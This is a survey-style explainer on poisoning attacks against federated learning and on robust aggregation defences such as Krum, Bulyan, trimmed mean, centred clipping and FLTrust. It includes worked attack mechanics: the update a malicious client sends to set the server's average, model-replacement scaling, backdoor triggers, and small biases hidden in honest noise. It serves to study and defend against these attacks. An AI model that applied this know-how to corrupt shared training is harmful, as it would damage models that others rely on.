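# Defending federated learning against targeted and untargeted poisoning attacks

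## Federated learning and the two kinds of poisoning attack

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server an update, which is the resulting change in the model's weights. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple does the same for speech recognition in Siri. Federated learning keeps raw data private, but it also prevents the server from checking an update against the data behind it. A dishonest client can therefore corrupt the model, which is called poisoning. A targeted attack causes a chosen error on chosen inputs while the model otherwise works normally. An untargeted attack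 lowers the model's accuracy on all or most inputs.

Defences against poisoning tend to address different attacks depending on whether they run on the clients' own devices or on the server. *Fabricated Flips* (2022) reports that researchers have shown the client-side defences to work only against targeted attacks. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reported that most server-side rules grew out of work on untargeted attackers, and that nobody had tried them on backdoors, which are targeted attacks that stay dormant until a trigger appears.

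### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term and gave the field its standard algorithm, Federated Averaging. A round goes like this:

1. The server draws a random set of clients, $S_t$, and sends each of them the current weights $w_t$.
2. Client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch, works out which way to shift the weights to reduce the error on that batch, shifts them a little and moves on to the next batch. After a fixed number of passes over its data it holds new weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
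3. The client sends the new weights to the server, and keeps the data.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples the chosen clients hold. Most later work writes the same step in terms of updates. Each client sends the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and the server multiplies the average difference by a server learning rate $\eta$ and adds the result to the old weights (with $\eta = 1$ the two versions agree). An update is a list of numbers, one per weight, and for one of the small image networks in the 2016 experiments it had 1,663,370 entries.

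Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images. The averaged model performed badly when the pair had started from different random weights, but when both had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending out the same starting weights.

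*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between cross-silo and cross-device federations. A cross-silo federation joins about 2 to 100 organisations, which are nearly always online and can take part in every round. A cross-device federation draws on a population of a million to ten billion phones or sensors, selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. The server cannot address a particular phone, and any given phone will probably take part in a task only once. The difference matters a good deal for defence because a server can keep a record of a hospital's behaviour over time but cannot do so for most phones.

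Clients also hold different data. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients when every client's examples amount to a random draw from the same pool. One person's typing or photographs are far from a random draw from everyone's, and some people use their phones far more than others. With such heterogeneous, or non-IID, data, a client's local error can be an arbitrarily poor guide to the error over the whole population, and honest updates point in different directions. This makes it hard to detect malicious updates by looking for unusual ones, because the server sees only the update and an honest client with unusual data may also send an unusual update.

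### How one client can set the average

Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data and the model has a single weight. Nine honest clients each send an update of +1, and the tenth, an attacker, wants the average to be −1. The ten updates must then sum to −10. Since the honest updates sum to +9, the attacker sends −19. The server computes (9 − 19)/10 = −1 and moves the weight in the opposite direction from the nine honest updates.

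Nothing here depends on the particular numbers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved it for every rule that multiplies the updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ by fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ and adds them up. If client $n$ wants the result to be $U$, it sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i$$

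For the plain average, where every $\lambda_i$ is $1/n$, this reduces to $V_n = nU - \sum_{i<n} V_i$, or 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19 in the example. The same formula works entry by entry when $U$ is a list of numbers, even a million of them. The server could cancel the attack by setting $\lambda_n$ to zero, but it would first have to identify the malicious client.

The formula requires the attacker to know what every other client is about to send. Blanchard and colleagues deliberately assume this knowledge to model a worst case. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) describes model replacement, which requires less knowledge. The attacker trains the model it wants and multiplies its update by $n/\eta$ before sending it. Late in training, honest clients have little left to correct and send updates close to zero, so averaging produces almost exactly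 the attacker's model. In the ten-client example, the attacker would send −10. If the others send about 0, the average is about −1, as desired; if they are still sending +1, it is only −0.1. Model replacement therefore works best when the global model has nearly converged. The attacker still needs to know the number of clients in the round, but can estimate it by trying several values and watching how the global model responds.

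An update of −19 is also easy to spot when the others are all 1. Robust aggregation rules use this to limit how far a few bad updates can move the result. Much of the later work on attacks and defences concerns harmful updates that don't stand out.

### What the attacker wants

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, separate the question of which inputs an attacker wants the model to get wrong from the question of whether the attacker cares what wrong answer it gives. A model that reads handwritten digits illustrates the combinations.

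| Attack | Inputs affected | Wrong answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | All or most | Any | The model misreads digits generally |
| Semi-targeted | A chosen class | Any | Sevens come out as anything but seven |
| Targeted | A chosen class or set | A chosen one | Sevens come out as ones |
| Backdoor | Those with a trigger or feature | Usually a chosen one | Any digit with a small cross in the corner comes out as one |

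An untargeted attack may lower a model's accuracy only slightly. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a company that takes a few percentage points off a competitor's accuracy. On FEMNIST, a standard set of handwritten characters, they put accuracy at 85% without an attack and 78 to 82% with one. The victim may never notice, because it has no way of knowing that the model could have reached 85%. At the other extreme, an attacker sends random weights and training fails to converge.

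An attack that makes the model misclassify a chosen class, without specifying which wrong label it should give, can fairly be called semi-targeted, although Shejwalkar and colleagues classify it as targeted. It falls between the two main types because the attacker chooses which class to harm, as in a targeted attack, but the damage is ordinary misclassification, which an untargeted attack causes across all classes.

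Backdoors differ in what triggers them. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock on a house. An attacker might train it to admit five particular people who have no right to enter, so that only a few specific inputs trigger the backdoor, or to admit anyone who wears a polka-dot bow, a pattern that any input can carry. Some backdoors respond to features that already occur in the world, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input at the time of use. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of cars photographed against a striped background.

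Papers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, treat backdoors as one kind of targeted attack, which is a more useful convention. Shejwalkar and colleagues list backdoor and targeted attacks separately, and class a backdoor with an artificial trigger as indiscriminate because the attacker can add the trigger to any input. "Byzantine" is even more confusing. Strictly, a Byzantine client is one that may send any update, so the word describes what the client can do, not its aim. But Lyu and colleagues count Byzantine attacks as a type of untargeted attack, while *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) applies the word to model poisoning in general and then divides those attacks by aim.

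### How the attacker does it

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples on a client and lets the ordinary training software compute the update from them. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the client and writes the update itself, as with the −19 in the earlier example. A data poisoner has no direct way to send −19, because every number in its update must be one that honest training could produce from some dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this limit with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. A model poisoner can send a gradient of 7, which no choice of data would produce.

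Label flipping, which means training on deliberately wrong labels, is the simplest form of data poisoning and can be targeted or untargeted. Relabelling every seven as a one is a targeted attack, while shuffling the labels at random is untargeted. A fixed rule from earlier work by Fang and colleagues changes label $y$ to $C - 1 - y$ when the number of classes $C$ is even. With ten digits, zeros become nines, ones become eights, and so on. This attack is untargeted because it changes the labels of every class to lower overall accuracy, even though it gives each image a specific wrong label. Saying that a defence was tested "against label flipping" therefore doesn't specify which kind of attack it withstood. According to *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, there is more work on targeted data poisoning than on the untargeted kind, which may have encouraged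 the belief that there are also more defences against targeted attacks.

### What the attacker knows and how many clients it controls

A threat model states what the attacker can see and do, and published threat models differ widely. Blanchard and colleagues assume the strongest attacker, a group of malicious clients that know the aggregation rule, see every honest update and act together. Khan and colleagues, like most of the defence literature, assume that the attacker knows the server's rule. By default, their attacker also sees the honest clients' gradients, though in some experiments it does not. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues start with a weaker attacker, a client that knows the shared model, its own trained copy and its own data, and they treat any further knowledge as extra.

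An attacker may not even be able to see the shared model. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that on real phones the model in training is separate from the model in use, so a user who feeds bad data to an app learns nothing about the training model. To see it, the attacker has to break into the device. They conclude that only two types of attacker are realistic. One is a data poisoner who cannot see the model and corrupts the data once, before training begins. The other is a model poisoner who sees the model whenever the server picks one of its clients, and who adjusts its updates as training goes on.

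The assumed share of bad clients varies just as widely. Khan and colleagues set it at 20% because that is a common benchmark. Shejwalkar and colleagues found attacks in the literature that assumed up to 25% and defences that assumed up to 50%. For cross-device systems, they estimated at most 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones, and 0.01% would still mean 100,000. If 0.1% of phones are bad and the server picks 50 at random each round, only about one round in twenty includes an attacker. In a small federation, by contrast, one corrupt bank among ten is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round.

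A single attacker may also register many fake clients and have them send similar updates, which is called a Sybil attack. The number of malicious clients then depends on how hard it is to open an account rather than on how many people are dishonest.

### How researchers measure success

Researchers usually measure an untargeted attack by how much it lowers main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. They train the model once without the attack and once with it, then subtract the second accuracy from the first. In the FEMNIST example, an attack that lowers accuracy from 85% to 80% has an impact of five percentage points.

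Main-task accuracy is nearly useless for measuring a backdoor attack. For example, a model might score 85% before an attack and 84.8% after it, yet give the attacker's answer on 95% of images with the trigger. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. They report main-task accuracy next to it because a backdoor that visibly damages the model has failed. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues define a successful attack as one in which the model keeps its performance on the original task and also learns the backdoor task.

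Overall accuracy can also make a targeted attack look like a strong untargeted one. Suppose a ten-class model gets 85% of every class right, and a targeted attack makes it classify every seven as a one. If a tenth of the test inputs are sevens, overall accuracy falls by 8.5 points to 76.5%. A careful test would report accuracy on the other nine classes separately, along with the share of sevens that the model classifies as ones. For a semi-targeted attack, it would instead report the share of sevens that the model misclassifies as any other digit.

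### Defence-based and attack-based treatments

Researchers studying poisoning can start from an attack or from a defence. Those who start from a defence propose a protective rule and examine what it withstands. For example, Blanchard and colleagues propose an aggregation rule, Krum, and prove that it tolerates $f$ Byzantine clients out of $n$ if $2f + 2 < n$ and the honest updates are accurate enough. With ten clients, the bound allows up to three Byzantine clients. *FedGraM* (2025) also starts from a defence, using a small trusted dataset at the server to counter untargeted attacks.

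An attack-based treatment starts with what an attacker can do and evaluates defences against the strongest known attack. It relies on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. For instance, Shejwalkar and colleagues make a poisoned update more harmful by increasing the amount of label-flipped data, up to the level that the server's rule will still accept.

A defence-based result covers only the attackers it assumes, and those assumptions can be narrower than they look. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) argues that many defences that supposedly need no knowledge of the attack still rely on a restricted threat model. An attack-based result can show that a defence fails, but a defence that withstands the attacks tried so far may still fail against a better one.

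Neither label is standard, and many papers do some of both. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and sorted the defences by how the server processes the updates, what information the server has, and the stage of training at which the defence acts. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides aggregation rules into outcome-centric and security-centric ones. It sorts other defences by whether they act on the data, the local updates, the global model or the server.

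## The view that the server should tolerate any bad update

A server that can't see its clients' data has little hope of identifying the dishonest ones, and future attacks may be new. Some researchers therefore don't try to predict the attack. They assume that up to $f$ of the $n$ clients in a round are Byzantine, replace the plain average with a robust aggregation rule, and prove that training still works.

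This view is attractive because it is general. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) covers crashes, faulty hardware and stalled computations, as well as malicious clients who know the whole system and collude, with a single proof. The server doesn't have to identify anyone, and the basic rules need no data on the server. Resisting attacks is not enough, though, because a server that always output zero would be immune to every attack and learn nothing, as Yin and colleagues point out. A useful proof must also limit how far the result can differ from what the honest clients would have produced alone.

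Most of the proofs cover a simpler update than the one in Federated Averaging. Each client sends a single gradient, the direction in which its error rises fastest, and the server takes one step the opposite way. The server combines the clients' messages the same way in both cases, but a guarantee for single gradients doesn't automatically carry over to clients that train for several passes before sending an update.

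### Median and trimmed mean

In a simple example, five clients train a model with a single weight. Four honest clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker sends −10. The updates sum to −5.8, so their mean is −1.16 and the weight moves in the opposite direction from the honest updates.

The median, the middle value once the server has sorted the updates, is 1.0. Real updates have many entries, and the coordinate-wise median applies the same idea to each entry $j$ separately:

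$$[\mathrm{med}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_j = \mathrm{median}\big([x_1]_j,\dots,[x_n]_j\big)$$

The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values of each entry and averages the rest. If $x_{(1),j} \le \dots \le x_{(n),j}$ are the sorted values, then

$$[\mathrm{trmean}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(i),j}$$

With $f = 1$ the server drops −10 and 1.2, and the average of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 is again 1.0.

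The limit on the attacker's influence matters more than this one result. Whatever update the attacker sends, both rules return a value between two honest ones, here 1.0 and 1.1. This holds for any $f$ below half of $n$, but once attackers are a majority, they supply the middle value.

Yin and colleagues worked out what this protection costs in accuracy. Suppose each of $n$ clients holds $s$ examples from the same distribution, and a share $\alpha = f/n$ of the clients is Byzantine. For strongly convex problems, whose loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, no algorithm can push the error below the order of

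$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}$$

The left-hand term is the error the attackers add, and the right-hand term is the ordinary sampling error from $sn$ examples. The trimmed mean reaches this limit, up to constants and logarithms. The median has an extra term of $1/s$, which stops mattering once each client has roughly as many examples as there are clients. Leaving constants aside, the two terms are equal when $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{n}$, so ten bad clients among a hundred add about as much error as sampling does. If the bad share stays the same, recruiting more clients reduces only the sampling error, and reducing the attackers' contribution requires more data from each honest client.

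These rates leave out the number of weights, $d$. An attacker who can change every entry slightly can move the whole update a long way. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules under a weaker assumption than Yin's: the honest gradients have bounded covariance but can be arbitrarily skewed. If $\sigma$ measures their spread in any one direction, the median and trimmed mean have an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha d}$, while the best estimators achieve $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}$. For the network with 1,663,370 weights in McMahan and colleagues' experiments, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 1,290. This is a worst case, but it explains why researchers kept looking for rules that treat an update as a whole.

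### The geometric median

The geometric median does so by extending the one-dimensional median to a full list of numbers. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\mathrm{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^n \|z - x_i\|$$

In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median. In the example, the distances to the five updates add up to 11.4 from the median, 1.0, and 17.68 from the mean, −1.16. The rule is robust because it does not square the distances. If it did, the minimum would be at the mean, and one remote point could move it anywhere. Like the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median tolerates any minority of bad clients.

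No formula gives the geometric median of long updates directly, so the server has to approximate it in steps. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses a smoothed form of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average of the updates, with each weight inversely proportional to the update's distance from the current estimate. Starting from an estimate of −1.16, the first step gives the attacker a weight of 0.11 and each honest client a weight between 0.42 and 0.49, which moves the estimate to about 0.40. Further steps bring it towards 1.0. The smoothing prevents division by zero when the estimate lands on an update.

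### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues instead had the server select one of the updates it received. The obvious rule, selecting the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, works against one attacker but fails against two. Suppose the four honest clients send the same values as before, while one attacker sends −100 and an accomplice sends −19.16. The mean of all six updates is then exactly −19.16. Since the mean minimises the sum of squared distances, the server selects the accomplice's update.

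The server could instead look at every group of $n-f$ updates and trust the most tightly packed group, but the number of groups grows exponentially. Krum, which takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, is a cheaper compromise:

1. For each update $x_i$, find the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours, $s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|x_i - x_j\|^2$.
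3. Select the update with the lowest score. If several tie, take the one from the client with the smallest identifier.

With $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, each update has two neighbours in the sum.

| Update | Two nearest | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
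| −10 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 118.81 + 121.00 = 239.81 |

The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie. Krum breaks ties by client identifier, so it returns 1.0 if the identifiers follow the order listed. Five clients, one of them an attacker, just satisfy Krum's condition, $2f + 2 < n$. Accomplices that send distant updates no longer help the attacker, because Krum can select a bad update only if it lies close to a group that must include honest updates.

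Because Krum selects a single update, an attacker can change its result by copying an honest client's update. If the attacker sends 0.9 rather than −10, two updates equal 0.9, each with a score of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, and Krum returns 0.9. The median and trimmed mean would still return 1.0. Krum also discards every update except the one it selects.

Multi-Krum recovers some of that work by averaging several updates with good scores. In the version of Blanchard and colleagues, the server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside, and repeats on the rest until it has $m$ updates, which multiplies the computation by $m$. They left open whether the server could compute the scores once and average the $m$ best updates. Later papers usually use "Multi-Krum" for this second rule, which needs less computation. In the example, with $m = 4$, it averages the four honest updates and returns their mean, 1.05.

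### Bulyan

Krum scores an update by its overall distance from the others, which in a large model can hide a large change to a single entry. Suppose honest updates vary by about $\sigma$ in each of $d$ entries. Two of them are then usually about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. An attacker could copy a typical honest update and change one entry by an amount on the order of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and the result would be no farther from the others than an honest update is. In the 1,663,370-weight network, a single weight could shift by roughly a thousand times its normal variation.

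*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) concludes from this weakness that convergence is not enough. A neural network's loss has many low points, some of them much worse than others, and an attacker with this much room can steer training towards a bad one without ever preventing it from settling. The paper's remedy, Bulyan, puts a check on each entry after the check on distance:

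1. Run Krum or a similar rule repeatedly, setting aside the winner each time, until the server has selected $\theta = n - 2f$ updates.
2. For each entry $j$, find the median of the selected values.
3. Keep the $\beta = \theta - 2f$ values closest to that median and average them:

$$[\mathrm{Bulyan}]_j = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i \in M_j}[x_i]_j$$

Here $M_j$ is the set of clients whose values the server keeps for entry $j$. A huge value in one entry can get through the Krum stage, but the averaging stage drops it. The guarantee needs $n \ge 4f + 3$, which means at least seven clients for one attacker, so the five-client example is too small. With ten clients and one attacker, the server selects eight updates and averages the six middle values of each entry.

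| Rule | Result in the example | Condition | Most bad clients in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.16 | $f = 0$ | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | $2f < n$ | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | $2f < n$ | 4 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | $2f < n$ | 4 |
| Krum (2017 form) | 1.0 | $2f + 2 < n$ | 3 |
| Multi-Krum (one pass, $m=4$) | 1.05 | $2f < n$ | 4 |
| Bulyan | Needs seven clients | $4f + 2 < n$ | 1 |

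The gap in tolerance between Krum and the median came from the details of the 2017 rule and its proof. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) slightly changes the number of distant updates that Krum's score leaves out, and proves that Krum then tolerates any minority of bad updates.

All these limits apply to the clients in one round, so a sample from a larger population can exceed them even when the population as a whole does not. If 20% of a very large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, four or more will be malicious in about 12% of rounds, which exceeds the 2017 limit for Krum. At least half will be malicious in about 3% of rounds. Larger samples make such rounds rarer. For every rule in the table except the two medians, the server also has to choose $f$ in advance, and it can't determine the right value from the updates.

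### What the theorems promise

A proof of robustness usually has two parts. It shows that the aggregate stays close to the true gradient in each round, and then that steps of this quality bring the loss down. Blanchard and colleagues write the requirement for a single round as

$$\langle \mathbb{E}F, g\rangle \ge (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 > 0$$

where $g$ is the true gradient, $\mathbb{E}F$ is the rule's average output and $\alpha$ is here an angle below 90 degrees. In words, the server's step must on average point downhill. They add a technical condition that limits how wildly the output can vary.

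Krum meets the requirement if the overall standard deviation of the honest gradients, multiplied by a factor $\eta(n,f)$, is less than the length of the true gradient. The published formula gives $\eta \approx 4.2$ for five clients with one attacker and $\eta \approx 9.1$ for ten clients with three. In the worked example, the four honest updates have a standard deviation of about 0.11. Multiplying this by 4.2 gives 0.47, well below their mean of 1.05, so the condition holds.

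The guarantee that the server can tolerate bad updates stops holding as training nears a minimum, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise from random batches remains. Attackers can hide bad updates in that noise. Blanchard and colleagues therefore read their theorem as a guarantee that the model reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", and it may go no further. Larger batches make this region smaller, since quadrupling the batch size halves the noise.

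These proofs show that the average loss over the honest clients' data falls. The theorem therefore addresses untargeted attacks, since an attacker who wants the model to fail on ordinary inputs has to raise this average. A backdoor can leave the average unchanged. If no honest client holds an image with the attacker's trigger, a model with the backdoor can have the same loss as one without it, so a theorem about the loss can't rule the backdoor out. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, call backdoors "orthogonal" to the attacks they treat. Experiments are needed to determine how well these rules resist backdoors in practice.

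Even against untargeted attacks, tolerance of bad updates depends heavily on assumptions about honest clients. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the median, the geometric median and Krum can fail with no attacker present. If an odd number of clients send +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. In a skewed distribution with mean 1.5 and median about 1.26, adding clients does not remove the gap. Their more realistic test used handwritten digits in which half the examples came from one class, a quarter from the next, and so on. Gradients from the same class resemble each other, so the rules kept selecting those from the common classes, and the model learned two classes and ignored the other eight. They suggest that the median and Krum may be adequate for standard image tasks with large batches, where the noise is close to a bell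 curve. Language data and imbalanced data are riskier.

### Why different data put a floor under the error

The failure on rare digits points to a limit that no cleverer rule can remove. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule $F$ by its robustness coefficient,

$$\kappa^\star(F) = \sup_{x,\,S}\; \frac{\|F(x) - h\|^2}{V}, \qquad V = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - h\|^2$$

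where $x$ stands for the whole list of updates, $S$ is any set of $n-f$ clients that might be the honest ones, and $h$ is the mean of their updates. The numerator is the rule's squared error, and $V$, the honest spread, measures how much the honest clients disagree among themselves. The coefficient is the worst ratio an attacker could ever bring about. In the worked example the honest mean is 1.05 and the honest spread is 0.0125. Krum's answer of 1.0 gives a ratio of 0.2 on these particular updates. The plain average gives 391, and the ratio would grow without limit if the attacker sent larger numbers.

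Every rule has a coefficient of at least $f/(n-2f)$. A small case shows why. Ten clients take part, up to two of them are bad, and the server receives eight updates of 0 and two of 1. There are two possible explanations:

- The two clients that sent 1 are attackers. All eight honest clients agree on 0, so a robust rule has to return 0.
- The two clients that sent 1 are honest and have unusual data, and two of the clients that sent 0 are attackers. The honest mean is then 2/8 = 0.25.

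The server receives the same ten numbers under either explanation, so it must give the same answer. If it returns 0 and the second explanation is true, the squared error is 0.0625. The honest spread is 0.1875, so the error is one third of the spread, which equals $f/(n-2f)$ for $n=10$ and $f=2$.

When clients hold similar data, this limit matters little, because the spread comes from random batches and larger batches reduce it. With heterogeneous data, the honest clients' gradients would differ even if each client used all its data. The error is then at least $f/(n-2f)$ times a spread that more computation can't remove. The two clients at 1 might be hospitals that treat a rare disease, and a server that receives only the updates can't distinguish them from two colluding attackers.

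### How good Multi-Krum is

Practitioners generally prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and Bareilles and colleagues set out to explain why. They study the one-pass rule, with scores that count one more neighbour than the 2017 version. When it averages the $n-f$ best updates, they prove that

$$\kappa^\star \le \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}} + \sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}} + \frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2$$

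and that the coefficient never exceeds the new upper bound for Krum, $(\sqrt{2}+1)^2\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$. The older bound for Krum, from *Fixing by Mixing*, had a 6 in place of $(\sqrt{2}+1)^2 \approx 5.83$, so the improvement for Krum itself is about 3%. They also construct bad cases that show how large each coefficient must be. For ten clients the formulas give these ranges.

| Bad clients | Least possible for any rule | Krum | Multi-Krum ($m = n-f$) |
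|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.80 to 6.6 | 0.50 to 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.0 to 7.8 | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.3 to 10.2 | 3.0 to 7.8 |

Multi-Krum has the better guarantee in every row. But the ranges overlap, and with two or three bad clients the lower end for Multi-Krum is above the lower end for Krum. So the theorems don't show which rule is more robust in the worst case, and the stronger evidence for Multi-Krum is still the experiments that Bareilles and colleagues cite. With three bad clients out of ten, Multi-Krum's coefficient is also at least four times the minimum possible for any rule.

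Bareilles and colleagues describe their 2026 result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, which seems too strong. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a guarantee for the same one-pass rule with any minority of attackers. That guarantee compares the error with the largest distance between two honest updates rather than with their average spread. The square of the largest distance is at most $2(n-f)$ times the spread, so the earlier result already implies a finite coefficient, though it is loose and gets worse as the federation grows. The 2026 paper contributes a much tighter coefficient.

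### Momentum and bucketing

Every rule so far uses no information from earlier rounds. An attacker can exploit this by repeating the same small error every round, keeping it well within the normal variation of honest updates. Over 1,000 rounds, a bias of 0.01 per round adds up to 10, while honest noise of 0.1 per round mostly cancels out and adds up to about 3. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, for some strongly convex problems, any rule without memory keeps an error of at least the order of $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ however long training runs, where $\delta$ is the share of bad clients, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest gradients and $\mu$ is the curvature of the loss.

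Their remedy is momentum. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_i^t = (1-\beta)\,g_i^t + \beta\,m_i^{t-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, and noise that is independent from round to round, the variance of the honest messages eventually falls to about a nineteenth of its former value. A constant bias doesn't shrink at all, so an attack that used to hide in the noise starts to stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum combined with a suitable robust rule converges. They also propose a rule of their own, centred clipping, which starts from an estimate $v$, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far any client can pull it:

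$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right)$$

If $v = 1$ and the limit $\tau$ is 0.5, the attacker's −10 pulls the estimate by only −0.5, and the five updates together move it to 0.94. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of clients. The rule is also compatible with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Krum compares every pair of updates, so it needs access to each one.

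Memory helps only if the same clients come back. Karimireddy and colleagues assume a fixed set of attackers and note that if the set could change every round, their impossibility result would apply to every algorithm, with or without memory. Banks that take part in every round fit this assumption well, but a phone that trains only once has no running average to send. Momentum also does not lower the heterogeneity floor, because averaging over time removes noise but not lasting differences between clients' data.

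Bucketing reduces the differences among honest updates. The server shuffles all the updates, averages them in small groups, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Suppose two of twenty clients are malicious and the server forms ten pairs. The variance among the averages of honest pairs is roughly half the variance among individual honest updates, so a client with unusual data is less likely to look like an outlier. But each attacker can spoil a whole pair, which can raise the bad share from 10% of clients to 20% of pairs, so bucketing works best when there are few attackers.

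Bareilles and colleagues group bucketing with nearest-neighbour mixing, the method that gives *Fixing by Mixing* its title. In mixing, the server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, itself included, before it applies the robust rule. In the worked example, all four honest updates become 1.05 and the attacker's becomes −1.75, so the median rises from 1.0 to the honest mean of 1.05. Both methods can bring a rule closer to the limit of $f/(n-2f)$, but neither can bring it below that limit.

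### Giving the server something to trust

The limit follows from the server having nothing but updates to go on. A few examples that it knows to be clean would change the problem, since it could then ask whether an update agrees with them instead of whether it agrees with the other clients. FLTrust is the best-known rule of this kind. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, describe its main ingredients as a root dataset on the server and a trust score for each client. A round works as follows:

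1. The server trains on its root dataset and obtains its own update, $g_0$.
2. It gives each client's update a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative: $T_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$.
3. It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$, so that nobody gains influence by sending large numbers.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights:

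$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_{i=1}^n T_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

An update of −10 points in the opposite direction from a reference of +1, so the server scores it zero and excludes it. The server would do the same if four of the five clients had sent that update. A trusted reference thus removes the need for an honest majority, which every rule without such a reference requires. Xiao and colleagues use this in their rule, BR-DRAG, which pulls each update towards a reference direction from a vetted root dataset instead of discarding those that point away from it. They prove that BR-DRAG converges on heterogeneous data under a weaker condition on the share of attackers than is usual.

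*FedGraM*, a defence against untargeted attacks, needs only one example per class. The server runs these examples through each client's model and takes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model's inner layers produce just before the final decision. It scales each embedding to length 1 and computes the cosine between every pair of classes, which gives a table called the Gram matrix. A good model keeps different classes apart, so the cosines between them are near zero, while a damaged model confuses them and the cosines approach 1. The server then computes the norm of the matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For ten classes, the norm is 10 if all the embeddings coincide and about 3.2 if they are all at right angles. The server discards the 30% of models with the highest norms and averages the rest.

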